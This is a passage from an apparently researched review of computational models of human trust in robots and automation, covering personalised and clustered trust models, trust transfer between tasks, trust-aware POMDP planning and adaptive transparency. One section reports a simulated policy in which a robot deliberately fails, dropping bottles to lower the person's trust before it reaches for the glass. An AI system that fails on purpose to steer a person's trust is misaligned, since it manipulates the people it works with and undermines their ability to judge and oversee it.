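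Guo and Yang's model had a typical error of about 7 points without any sensors. The two experiments differed too much to compare directly, but the figures suggest that future studies should show that sensors improve on a model that has only the machine's record and a few ratings, tested on the same people and task.

In one of the ten tests, the model's errors for individual participants in the satellite experiment ranged from 7 to 21 points. The model did worst for people whose trust rose and fell sharply. Rindfuss and colleagues think this is because it uses the same weights for everyone, which smooths out such swings. Sensors would be most useful for tracking these people's trust, since an occasional rating is usually enough for someone whose trust barely changes.

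## How can a model be fitted to a new person or task?

Rindfuss and colleagues used one set of weights for everyone. Giving each person their own weights requires data from that person, and a machine has none when that person first uses it. A similar problem arises when a familiar machine starts a new task. A homeowner may have seen a robot fetch cans for a month but never carry a glass vase, and the equations described so far have no term for how much experience with the cans should affect trust in the robot to carry the vase.

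A designer can use one average model for everyone, fit a personal model to the new user's first ratings, assign the user to a group of similar people, or carry trust over from related tasks.

### One model for everyone, or one for each person

An average model needs no data from a new user, but it ignores differences between people. Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) argue in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* that fully personal models need more data than a company could quickly collect from each customer. With too little data, a personal model can predict worse than a shared one. In Xu's drone study, Lee and Moray's equation predicted trust better when all the roboticists shared one version than when each had their own.

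Guo and Yang reduce this danger by basing their prior on earlier users. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) applied the same Beta model to a task where success is harder to define. Forty-five adults searched 100 simulated houses. At each house, a drone recommended either sending in a soldier immediately or sending in an armoured robot first. Using the robot took about 10 seconds, but a soldier who met a threat without it lost 5 points of health.

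Bhat and colleagues counted a recommendation as a success if following it gave a better immediate result than doing the opposite. Sending the robot into a house that turned out to be empty therefore counted as a failure, even if the precaution was sensible. Participants rated their trust after every house. The model used the first 20 ratings and then one in every five, about 36 in all, and its typical error was 0.127. Guo and Yang reached a much lower error, about 0.07, with half as many ratings, so the number of ratings a personal model needs probably depends a good deal on the task.

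### Sorting people into groups

Bhat and colleagues also grouped their participants by prediction error and average log trust, the two features Guo and Yang had used, and found the same three types. They then compared the types using personality questionnaires that participants had completed beforehand. Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than either Bayesian decision makers or oscillators, and they were less extraverted than oscillators. They also tended to be less agreeable than the other two types, but neither difference was significant.

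If such links are reliable, a questionnaire could suggest someone's type before they use the machine. But the researchers tested eight traits, and only the link with expectations is about strong enough to remain statistically significant after a standard correction for that many tests. They did not test whether the traits could classify a new person. Oscillators also reported more frustration than Bayesian decision makers, but only after the task, so frustration can't help classify a newcomer.

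Liu and colleagues grouped people by the shape of their trust curves. Participants watched a recording of a simulated self-driving car pass through ten intersections, rated their trust after each one, and pressed a key whenever they wanted to take over. The car usually braked early and smoothly, but sometimes braked late and hard, close to the stop line. The researchers calculated 12 features for each of 138 people, including initial trust, the speed at which trust fell after a late stop, and average trust when pedestrians were present. A clustering algorithm produced a "confident" group of 102 and a "skeptical" group of 36. Skeptical participants began with less trust, lost it faster after a late stop, and trusted the car less afterwards.

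Using a separate model for each group cut the mean squared error by 31% compared with one model for everyone, and so cut the typical error by about 17%. In the same test, separate models by age cut the mean squared error by 5%, and separate models by gender or driving style did not help. Demographics also did not predict clinicians' baseline trust.

The 31% is probably too optimistic for a new user. Liu and colleagues grouped people by their whole trust record, including the average ratings they then predicted, so knowing that someone was in a low-trust group already provided much of the information being predicted. Age and gender did not have this advantage. The figure therefore shows roughly how much a car's predictions could improve if the driver's group were already known. Liu and colleagues suggest that a little early data could identify the group, but they did not test this.

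An invented example shows how such a test might go. Before giving any ratings, a new driver has a 26% chance of being skeptical, because that is the share of skeptical drivers in this sample. Suppose initial trust averages 85 among confident drivers and 60 among skeptical ones, with a standard deviation of 15 in both groups. If the driver's first rating is 65, Bayes' rule raises the chance that the driver is skeptical to 45%. The car then brakes late, and the driver's trust drops by 15 points. If the average drop is 5 for confident drivers and 20 for skeptical ones, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, the chance rises to 54%. This is still too close to even to place the driver in either group with confidence. Until more ratings arrive, the car could average the two groups' predictions, weighted by these chances.

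The second rating was informative only because the car had made a mistake. Similarly, a personal model fitted only to ratings given while a machine works perfectly is of little use for predicting how the user will react to its first failure, however many ratings there are.

### Optimists, pessimists and everyone else

Williams and colleagues (2025) compared all three kinds of model (average, group and personal) on the same dataset. Each of the 51 participants supervised the robot formation for two full sessions while doing subtractions. Participants reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and each rise or fall counted as 5 points. If 45 seconds passed without a report, the simulation paused for one.

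The model is "event-triggered", which means that it samples a signal only when the signal has changed noticeably. It takes a new reading when the share of survivors found has moved far enough, or when the supervisor has moved the slider far enough. This suits a supervisor and robots that communicate only now and then. Performance, P, is the recent rate of finding survivors minus half the average rate so far. Williams and colleagues treat a negative value as performance below expectation and use different coefficients for it:

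below expectation: trust_(k+1) = A2 × trust_k + B2 × P_k + G2

at or above expectation: trust_(k+1) = A5 × trust_k + B5 × P_k + G5

The numbering comes from six modes, four of which only keep trust within the scale. The model is first-order because it uses only the latest value of trust. Adding the value before that hardly changed the predictions for any participant.

The researchers fitted the equations to each person's first session and then grouped people by A2 and A5 alone:

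| Group | Share of people | A2 | A5 | B2 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | 0.998 | 0.997 | 24.2 | 8.88 |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | 0.988 | 0.997 | −2.72 | −4.78 |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | 0.996 | 0.971 | 202 | 114 |

The closer A is to 1, the more slowly trust changes. For pessimists, A2 is smaller than A5, so their trust changes faster when performance is poor. For example, if a pessimist's trust is 85 and performance is so close to expectation that the middle term vanishes, the group's fitted constants (G2 = 0.932 and G5 = 0.275) make trust fall by 0.09 points per step when performance is just below expectation and rise by 0.02 when it is just above. For optimists, A5 is smaller, so trust changes faster when performance is good. For the ambivalent group, the two values are nearly equal.

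Only a third of people were pessimists by this definition, and a few showed the reverse. If failures always weighed more than successes, almost everyone should be a pessimist. But the clustering left out B, the direct weight on performance, which still shows a negativity bias in most of these people. In the ambivalent group, a shortfall moves trust 2.7 times as much as an equally large surplus, and even among the "optimists" it moves trust 1.8 times as much. The pessimists' B values are negative, which is odd because it means that better performance slightly lowers their trust. Perhaps the measure of performance missed what these people were reacting to. A designer would do better to estimate the size and direction of the bias than to assume them.

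The optimistic group is also very small, with only 4 people. The percentages correspond to groups of 29, 16 and 4, or 49 people in all, and Williams and colleagues do not account for the other two participants.

On the second session, the average model had a larger worst-case error than the personal or group models. The pessimistic and optimistic group models had smaller worst-case errors than the personal ones. Williams and colleagues think the personal models had fitted quirks of the first session that did not recur in the second. That is plausible, but a fair comparison would test every model on the same people, because the worst error among four people will usually be smaller than the worst among 49, whichever model makes the predictions. Grouping people also did not reduce the data needed in this study, because the researchers had to fit a personal model to a full session before they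 could assign anyone to a group.

### Do the same groups keep appearing?

Several studies found a group with persistently low trust. Chung and Yang classed 19% of their participants as disbelievers, and Liu and colleagues classed 26% of theirs as skeptical. The other groups depend heavily on what the researchers measured. Guo and Yang's three types recur in Bhat and colleagues' data, but both teams used the same model and the same two features. Williams and colleagues define pessimists by how fast their trust changes, and these pessimists can have quite high trust. *On Modeling Human Trust in Automation* divides people into "followers" and "preservers" according to how they behave.

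Most of these studies used k-means clustering, which divides people into groups even if they differ only by degree. The groups can still be useful in that case, but their boundaries are arbitrary. It is also unclear whether a person's type stays the same across machines. Someone who distrusts a drone's detector might trust an automated car, and none of these studies tested the same people on a second kind of machine.

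### Carrying trust from one task to another

*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single trust value with a function that assigns a level of trust to every task. When a person sees the robot succeed or fail at one task, the whole function changes, but it changes most for similar tasks.

One version uses a Gaussian process, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a function whose values are similar for similar inputs. Each task has a position on a map, and two tasks at distance d have a similarity of e^(−d²). In an invented example, a person starts with trust of 0.50 in every task and then watches the robot try to pick up a can. If the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, Bayes' rule gives:

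| Task | Distance | Similarity | Trust after a success | Trust after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the can again | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Pick up a cup | 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Follow a person | 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The positions come from the words that describe each task. A language tool turns each word into 50 numbers, and words with similar uses get similar numbers. The model learns from people's ratings how to reduce these numbers to a position on a three-dimensional map, so it can place a task that nobody has rated. Soh and colleagues also built a neural network that learns its own rule for updating trust, and a hybrid that adds a learned correction to the Bayesian update.

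The experiment involved 32 people and two machines, a real household robot and a self-driving car in virtual reality. Participants sorted 12 tasks by type and difficulty, then rated their trust in the machine for three of them on a seven-point scale. They watched it perform two other tasks, succeeding at both or failing at both, and rated their trust for the original three again. Afterward, trust in the household robot for a task differed from trust for the watched task by 0.28 points if the two tasks were of the same type and by 1.78 points if they were of different types.

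Trust after a success also transferred more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. After the car succeeded, the gap in trust was 1.25 points for easier tasks and 2.43 for harder ones. The distance between two tasks is the same in both directions, so distance alone can't produce this difference. Soh and colleagues therefore give the Gaussian process some imaginary past successes and failures, so that tasks that seem difficult can start with lower trust.

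They tested the models on people left out of the training data, and separately on tasks left out of it. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Household, new people | Driving, new people | Household, new tasks | Driving, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Gaussian process with imaginary experience | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
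| Neural network | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| One trust value for all tasks | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Trust that never changes | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |

The hybrid was still off by about one point on the seven-point scale, and it beat a single trust value by between a seventh and a third of a point. But it needed no ratings from the new people, only a record of what they had watched and earlier users' ratings of a range of related tasks. The approach suits a household robot that has been present for everything its owner has seen it do, but a rental car has no record of the driver's experience with other cars.

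The map's accuracy also depends on the quality of the descriptions. After a robot had steered around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the model predicted trust of 0.86 for "go to the table" and 0.61 for "pick up a banana". Both seem reasonable, but the model also predicted 0.83 for "navigate to the moon", which the robot could not do.

Some trust carries over even between tasks with little in common. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated AI assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, in random order. The assistant was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time respectively, and participants saw the correct answer after every trial. Someone who finished one task believing the assistant was right 80% of the time began the next with an estimate about 9 points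 higher than someone who had finished at 50%. These are beliefs about accuracy, not trust itself, but they suggest a transfer model should include a person's general impression of the machine as well as a map of tasks.

Biswas and colleagues also found that each extra point on a five-point measure of general propensity to trust automation was associated with a starting estimate 8.4 points higher. Asking new users a few questions beforehand can therefore give a better starting value than using the same one for everyone. Within a task, people changed their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, which may partly explain why a learned correction helped Soh and colleagues' model.

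Similarity and difficulty don't cover everything that matters about a task. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used the AI agent OpenClaw for five tasks. Their average trust was 3.10 for drafting an email, compared with 3.85 to 3.95 for three advisory or low-stakes tasks, and they most wanted to approve the agent's actions first when it was drafting an email. The study attributes this to discomfort with actions that can't be undone. A map of tasks based on word meanings might put drafting an email next to drafting a private note, so a designer would have to add the consequences of a mistake as a separate feature.

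## How does a robot plan when it cannot observe trust?

A map of tasks can help a household robot predict which jobs its owner will trust it with, but the robot must still choose which to do first. Each attempt can change how the owner responds to the next, so the job with the best immediate result may be a poor first choice for the session as a whole. The standard tool for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds actions and rewards to a model of a hidden state.

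### The parts of a POMDP

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate the idea with a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot has to act without being sure where it is. When trust is the hidden state, the robot knows where it is but is unsure how the person will react:

| Part | General meaning | When trust is hidden |
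|---|---|---|
| States | Everything about the present that affects what happens next | The person's trust, plus visible facts such as which objects are still on the table |
| Actions | What the robot can choose to do | Which object to pick up |
| Transitions | The chance of each next state, given the present state and the action | How likely a success is to raise trust, or a failure to lower it |
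| Observations | What the robot can detect, and how likely each signal is in each state | Whether the person intervenes |
| Rewards | The value of each action in each state | Points for a cleared object, a penalty for a broken one |
| Belief | The probability of each state, given everything so far | For example, a 30% chance that trust is high |

The robot updates its belief by filtering after every action and response. The belief sums up the history, so a plan, called a policy, can be a rule that assigns an action to every possible belief. The best policy has the highest expected total reward. Designers usually include a discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for slightly less.

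A POMDP treats actions that change the situation and actions that gather information the same way. By reaching for a wine glass, a robot may clear it from the table, raise the owner's trust and learn whether the owner will let the robot handle it.

### A bottle or a glass?

Suppose a robot has to clear a bottle and a glass. The bottle is worth 1 point, and the person never stops the robot from clearing it. The glass is worth 3 points if the person lets the robot clear it and nothing if they intervene. People with high trust let the robot clear the glass 90% of the time, and people with low trust let it do so 30% of the time. The robot initially assigns a 30% probability to high trust. Clearing the bottle turns low trust into high trust half the time.

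If the robot starts with the glass, the chance of no intervention is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, so the expected total is

0.48 × 3 + 1 = 2.44

If it starts with the bottle, the chance of high trust rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 before it reaches for the glass. The chance of no intervention is then 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.69, and the expected total is

1 + 0.69 × 3 = 3.07

A robot that compared only immediate rewards would start with the glass, which is worth 1.44 points on average at that stage, while the bottle is worth 1. Starting with the bottle is better by 0.63 points overall because it can raise trust. This advantage shrinks as the initial chance of high trust rises, and it disappears if trust is certain to be high from the start.

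### Clearing a real table

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a planner of this kind for a robot arm that clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the arm moves toward an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. Participants knew the rewards in advance:

| Result | Bottle | Can | Glass |
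|---|---|---|---|
| Robot clears the object | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers learned the rest of the model from data on 222 people who watched videos of the arm online. Participants chose whether to intervene, saw the result, and answered four questions about their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. In one round of data collection the robot always succeeded, and in another it often failed. The team's first report, *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), covers only the 76 people from the round without failures.

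The trust equation is linear:

new trust = α × old trust + β + noise

The values of α and β and the size of the noise differ for each combination of object and result. Trust rose after a success, fell after a failure, and stayed level or dipped slightly after an intervention. The higher trust was, the more a failure lowered it. Chen and colleagues made planning possible by converting the equation into a table of probabilities for moving between seven levels of trust.

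A second pair of equations connects trust to what the person does:

b = S(γ × trust + η)

P(no intervention) = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

Here b is how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed with this object, γ and η are numbers fitted for that object, and S again turns any number into a probability. Suppose b is 0.6. For the glass, the expression in brackets in the second equation is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9 = −1.8, so the person lets the robot continue only 14% of the time. If b rises to 0.8, the person lets it continue 65% of the time. For a bottle, the same rise in b increases this only from 65% to 69%. Building trust therefore helps mainly with the glass, and the robot can build it with the bottles at little risk.

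The second equation also implies, oddly, that someone who is certain the robot will succeed would still stop it from taking a bottle 27% of the time, but from taking the glass only 5% of the time. This happens because a small reward counts in the equation as a weak reason to leave the robot alone.

The evidence that trust improves predictions of interventions is weak. Chen and colleagues compared their model with one in which people's belief in the robot never changes. The log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the observed choices, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without it. The model with trust has at least three more numbers to fit, and a common rule of thumb is to subtract one unit of log-likelihood for each, which cancels the gain. Both of their reports give the same two figures even though the later one had almost three times as many participants, so the comparison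 probably reflects only the first 76 participants.

The main experiments compared the planner with a short-sighted baseline that ignored changes in trust. The planner cleared the bottles first, then the can, then the glass, while the baseline cleared them in the opposite order. The robot never failed, but participants did not know in advance that it wouldn't. The robot estimated trust without access to the questionnaire answers. In the online experiment, 101 people watched videos of the robot using the planner and 100 watched videos of it using the baseline. In the laboratory, 10 people worked with each version of the real arm and could press a button to stop it.

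| Measure | Online | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage in total reward, in standard deviations | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Reduction in interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Reduction in interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |

Both differences in reward were statistically significant. The effect with the real robot was very large, but each group had only 10 people, so the 71% reduction means that two people protected the glass instead of seven. Chen and colleagues suggest that the online effect was smaller because participants were watching videos and some were not paying full attention.

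The experiments show that the order of the objects matters, but not that the robot needed to estimate trust to find a good order. A fixed rule to start with the least risky object would have produced the same sequence, but the researchers did not test one. Their baseline was also easy to beat. It assumed that people's behaviour never changes, so the order affected its predicted total only through the discount factor, which was 0.99 per step. A glass worth 1.44 points, as in the invented example, loses less than 0.06 points if the robot takes it fifth instead of first. The baseline therefore chose the order most likely to alarm a wary user for a negligible predicted gain.

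In their first report, Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in average trust between the two conditions. The planner did better because it reached for the glass later, when trust had already risen. The researchers also found that early successes raised trust more than later ones, which their equation could not represent. They used the data from the real robot to refit it with separate coefficients for the first two steps and the last three. The new plan moved the can to second place, where a success would raise trust more.

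### When more trust makes things worse

Because the robot never failed in these experiments, every intervention lost the team points. Chen and colleagues then computed what the planner would do if the robot dropped the glass 90% of the time. Letting the robot try is then worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, while an intervention leaves the score unchanged. In the earlier example, starting with the glass now yields 0.48 × (−7.8) + 1 = −2.74, and starting with the bottle yields 0.69 × (−7.8) + 1 = −4.38. The order reverses, and starting with the glass is now better, because a person with more trust is more likely to stand by while the robot breaks it. The plan for the full table also starts with the glass, when people are most likely to step in.

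The researchers also simulated 10,000 runs each of a policy that maximizes reward and one that maximizes trust. In this version, the robot could fail on purpose, and a bottle was worth only 0.3 points. Under the reward-maximizing policy, the robot began with the can to test the person's trust. If the person did not intervene, the robot dropped the bottles to lower that trust before reaching for the glass. The reward-maximizing policy averaged −1.33 points, and the trust-maximizing policy averaged −1.67.

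That gap is only a tenth of a standard deviation. One likely reason is that the trust-maximizing policy also started with the glass, since an intervention would prevent a failure that would damage trust. The simulated people behaved exactly as the learned model predicts, so these runs don't show how real people would respond.

### Adding self-confidence

The table-clearing model explains interventions by trust and the size of the risk, and leaves out self-confidence. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, treat both trust and self-confidence as hidden states that are either high or low. Their model has the states, actions, transitions and observations of a POMDP but no reward. It can estimate a person's state and predict the next one, but a designer would have to add a reward before it could choose the machine's actions.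 *When To Seek Help* and *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* add rewards to related models, the first to plan a robot's requests for assistance and the second to control a machine's transparency.

The data came from 340 people who played an online game ten times, using a mouse to steer a penguin past six obstacles. Before each round they could switch on an "automation assistant", which only multiplied their mouse input by a number between 0.7 and 1.5, so it helped some players and hindered others. The multiplier moved to a different range after the fifth round to provoke changes in trust. Players rated their trust and self-confidence after every round. Williams and colleagues gave the model the players' choices about the assistant and their self-confidence ratings as observations, and reserved the trust ratings for checking its predictions.

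| Trust | Self-confidence | Chance of switching the assistant on |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 51% |
| Low | High | 10% |
| High | Low | 50% |
| High | High | 89% |

In models such as Gao and Lee's, reliance depends on trust minus self-confidence, so people with high trust and low self-confidence should rely on automation most. Here they relied on it only half the time, while people with high trust and high self-confidence relied on it most.

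The table also shows that reliance is useful evidence of trust mainly when a player has high self-confidence. Seeing such a player switch the assistant on multiplies the odds of high trust by about 8.5, but the same action leaves the odds almost unchanged when self-confidence is low. This makes the model's labels less certain, because Williams and colleagues used the usual link between trust and reliance to decide which fitted states to call high trust, and that link is nearly absent when self-confidence is low.

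The model scored 0.72 for reliance, 0.69 for trust and 0.62 for self-confidence on the same ranking score as the driving forecasts, where guessing gives 0.5. Predicting reliance by subtracting people's self-confidence ratings from their trust ratings scored only 0.58. However, the researchers scored the model on the same people whose data they used to fit it, which gives it an advantage over simple subtraction. When they fitted the model to half the participants and tested it on the other half, its log-likelihood was only about 3% worse, so overfitting probably does not explain the whole difference.

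The transitions suggest that self-confidence affects whom people credit or blame. When players improved on both collisions and time, those with high self-confidence nearly always kept the level of trust they already had. When players got worse on both, those who were low in trust and self-confidence moved to high trust at least 98% of the time, which Williams and colleagues interpret as blaming themselves. High self-confidence could also protect trust. If the assistant was in its middle or highest range and both results got worse, more than 99% of players with high trust and low self-confidence lost their trust, compared with 6% or fewer of those with high self-confidence. (The article's text says that both groups lost trust, but its tables show this split.)

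Some of the fitted probabilities are hard to believe as descriptions of behaviour. Among players who were low in both and had just improved on both measures, the chance of moving to high trust was 99.8% when the assistant reduced their mouse input, 1.6% in the middle range and 55% when it amplified the input strongly. Psychology may explain part of this, and a shortage of data may too. The model has 72 combinations of hidden state and action, and the 340 people provide roughly 3,000 transitions between rounds, an average of about 42 per combination and far fewer for the rare ones.

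### What the planner has to assume

A model with only two trust levels has to represent a gradual loss of trust as a growing chance of one sudden drop. More levels would be more realistic but need much more data. The joint model already has 152 numbers to fit, of which 144 describe transitions. With three levels each for trust and self-confidence, the same design would need 667. Chen and colleagues could use seven levels because their equation, which assumes that trust follows a straight line, needs only three numbers for each combination of object and result, whereas a freely fitted table would need 42. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) avoids fixed levels by storing the two parameters of a Beta model.

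The researchers chose the rewards in the table-clearing study rather than measuring them, and that choice can determine whether the robot should build trust at all. The robot earns 3 points for clearing the glass and loses 9 for breaking it. If it drops the glass with probability f, letting it try is worth 3 − 12f points on average, so more trust is harmful once f exceeds 25%. If the penalty were 3 points instead of 9, the threshold would be 50%. Whether a robot that drops the glass 40% of the time should build trust therefore depends on how expensive its owner's glasses are.

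Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, planned routes for a self-driving car using a trust model learned from 100 people online. They gave the car 3 points for handling a pedestrian and 2 for handling an obstacle, because they considered the pedestrian harder. Other things being equal, the planner would therefore prefer a street with a pedestrian to one with an obstacle, though passengers might not. In a driving simulator, 11 people who took the trust-based route generally gave more positive answers afterward than 11 who took a route planned without trust. The comparison was too small to show whether the rewards were well chosen. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) replaces rewards with requirements written in formal logic. The designer no longer has to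 assign points to each outcome but still has to decide what to require.

Computation limits how far ahead a robot can plan. A complete plan has to specify what to do after every possible series of responses. With two actions and two possible responses, there are 2 plans for one step, 8 for two steps, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than 2 billion for five. Kaelbling and colleagues show how to discard plans that are not the best choice for any belief, which usually eliminates most of them. But no method is likely to be fast in every case. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* proves that planning with partly observed states is PSPACE-complete. Such problems are considered even less likely than NP-complete ones to have a fast general solution. When all states are visible, planning time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem.

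The number of states also grows quickly. Chen and colleagues count 4^N states for N objects in the table-clearing task, or 1,024 for five objects and about 262,000 for nine. Their solver, which works out an action for every belief in advance, can handle roughly nine objects at most. Online solvers can handle larger problems because they search ahead only from the current belief and repeat the search after each response. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) uses an online solver to track a person's intentions and capabilities as well as trust.

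*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) presents a method for planning the lane changes of a car that meets the same human driver repeatedly. The method separates the driver's strategy, which can change quickly, from beliefs that change slowly over many encounters, and it replans over a limited number of future steps. Planning fewer steps ahead requires less computation, but it can miss the benefit of building trust, which may come after the last step considered.

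## Does automation that adapts to trust improve reliance?

The table-clearing robot used its estimate of trust to decide which object to pick up next. Other trust-aware automation keeps the same task but changes how it interacts with the user, for example by showing more evidence, giving a warning or asking for help. Several trials found better decisions or higher scores after such changes. It is less clear that estimating trust produced these gains, because few of the trials also tested a simple rule that ignored trust.

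### The adaptive loop

Trust-aware automation repeats three steps. It estimates the user's trust, compares this with what the automation can currently do, and changes something if the two don't match. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, in *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*, distinguish changes to the automation's behaviour, its transparency and its level of autonomy. A drone with a threat detector could, for example, make these changes:

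| What changes | If the supervisor trusts the detector too much | If the supervisor trusts it too little |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Show the camera image beside the report | Show how often recent reports were right |
| Warnings | Warn that fog has made the detector unreliable | Point out that most of the supervisor's cross-checks were unnecessary |
| Explanations | Give reasons why the report could be wrong | Give reasons that support the report |
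| Autonomy | Require approval before the drone acts | Offer to handle a few low-risk reports alone |
| Speed | Slow down to leave time for checking | Slow down until the supervisor has seen it work |
| Task allocation | Send doubtful images to the supervisor | Start with images the detector handles well |
| Requests for help | Ask for a second opinion | Ask for help instead of risking a visible mistake |

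Trust ratings can't be compared directly with the automation's accuracy, so most working systems either compare the user's choices with the automation's capability or pick the action with the highest expected reward under their model.

The change itself can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Hussein and colleagues describe work by Clare, whose model of people supervising unmanned vehicles predicted that higher expectations would improve performance. To raise expectations, Clare showed people how their progress compared with that of high performers, but this probably frustrated them, and their expectations seem to have fallen.

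### Three outcomes that can move apart

Studies of adaptive automation often treat higher trust, better-matched reliance and better joint performance by the person and the machine as if they were the same. Reliance is well matched when people accept correct help and reject incorrect help.

Trust and reliance can rise while decisions get worse, as an invented example shows. A detector is right in 70 of 100 reports. At first, the supervisor accepts 60 of the correct reports and 10 of the wrong ones. The detector then starts displaying reassuring messages, trust rises, and the supervisor accepts 69 of the correct reports and 28 of the wrong ones. The number of good decisions falls from 80 (60 correct reports accepted and 20 wrong ones rejected) to 71 (69 accepted and 2 rejected).

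The effect on joint performance depends on how well the supervisor judges images alone. If the supervisor gets 80% of the rejected cases right, the team's score falls from 84 to about 71. But if the supervisor gets only 10% right, the score rises from 63 to about 69, even though reliance has become less well matched.

Clare also tried to change people's initial trust by describing the automation favourably or unfavourably. The model predicted that lower trust would help because operators would step in more often, as the task required. Overall, performance did not differ between the groups, and people with lowered trust made more errors, perhaps because they had more to do. But among frequent video gamers, those with lowered trust did better than those with raised trust.

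By contrast, *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* reports a 2026 trial in which users trusted a new lane-changing controller significantly more than the alternatives, while task performance was comparable. The alternatives stay influential by being unpredictable, so that human drivers cannot learn to exploit them. The new controller tracks whether the driver expects the car to give way and uses predictable driving as a stand-in for trust, instead of estimating trust. The result is therefore evidence that people prefer a predictable car, but it is little evidence about the effects of adapting to a trust estimate.

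### Choosing how much information to show

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built and tested a complete loop that adjusts transparency. Participants in an online game searched 15 buildings per mission as fast as possible. Half the buildings contained gunmen. Before entering each building, participants chose light armour, which made the search take 3 seconds but added a 20-second penalty if gunmen were inside, or heavy armour, which always took 7 seconds. A robot surveyed the building first and recommended which armour to wear, and its recommendation was right 70% of the time.

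At low transparency, the robot reported only whether it had found gunmen and which armour to wear. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger its sensor had detected. High transparency also included seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could judge for themselves.

The model is a POMDP with two hidden states, trust and workload, each either high or low. The robot estimates trust from compliance (whether the person follows the recommendation) and workload from response time. The chance that either state changes depends on the current recommendation, whether the previous one was right, and the level of transparency. The researchers fitted the model to data from 196 people who had each completed one mission at each transparency level.

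In the fitted model, people with high trust follow the recommendation 97.9% of the time, and people with low trust reject it 99.7% of the time, so a single choice almost determines the trust estimate. The model gives a new user an 87% chance of having high trust, and updating on one rejection lowers that to 13%. Low trust in this model therefore means little more than having just rejected a recommendation. Response time is weaker evidence of workload, since a response faster than about 1.2 seconds is only more likely to come from someone with low workload.

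The reward has two parts, both measured in seconds lost:

reward = ζ × decision reward + (1 − ζ) × response-time reward

The decision reward is minus the time lost through the armour choice, and the response-time reward is minus the time the person takes to choose. When ζ is 0.50, the two times count equally. At 0.91, a second lost through a poor choice counts about ten times as much as a second taken to choose, and at 0.95 it counts 19 times as much. Each of the three adaptive policies used one of these values.

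When the robot recommends light armour, following it takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, while wearing heavy armour takes only 7. When the robot recommends heavy armour, following it takes 7 seconds, while rejecting it takes 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 23 = 17 on average. Someone who sees only the recommendation should therefore always wear heavy armour. The robot is useful only if the extra information helps people recognize when light armour is safe.

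The policies reflect this difference in risk. When the robot recommends light armour and the person probably has high trust, the robot tends to show more information to guard against overtrust. Under the policy with equal weights, it moves up to medium transparency if workload is also probably high. It does so at lower levels of estimated trust if its previous recommendation was right. Under the other two policies, it moves up to high transparency when high trust is very likely.

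When the robot recommends heavy armour, the equal-weights policy sets transparency to build or keep trust. It shows the sensor bar if trust is probably low, and removes it if trust is probably high, workload is probably low and the previous recommendation was right. Showing less does not always reduce workload. In the fitted model, people with high workload were more likely to recover with the sensor bar (medium transparency) than with the recommendation alone (low transparency), perhaps because the recommendation alone left them unsure what to do. The policy never shows the thermal images, because they take too long to study.

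Akash and colleagues tested the policies in two more experiments, in which each person completed three missions in random order. In the first, 100 people used the policies with weights of 0.50 and 0.95 and a robot that always showed everything. In the second, 97 people completed one mission with the policy weighted 0.91, one at fixed medium transparency and one at fixed high transparency. The analysis also included the earlier missions at fixed transparency levels.

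Decisions and response times both differed clearly between transparency policies (χ² ≈ 230 for each, 6 degrees of freedom), but this test doesn't show that adapting was better. Participants made the best decisions when the robot always showed everything, and responded faster at fixed low or medium transparency. All three adaptive policies fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures. The policy with a weight of 0.91 led to better but slower decisions than fixed medium transparency.

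A designer can therefore use the weight to trade accuracy against speed, but a random mixture of levels could do that too. Suppose a mission requires 130 seconds of searching and 20 of thinking at low transparency, and 100 and 50 at high transparency. Choosing the level by coin toss at each building would average about 115 seconds of searching and 35 of thinking. An adaptive policy is worthwhile only if it does better than this on one measure without doing worse on the other. The experiments did not include a random mixture for comparison.

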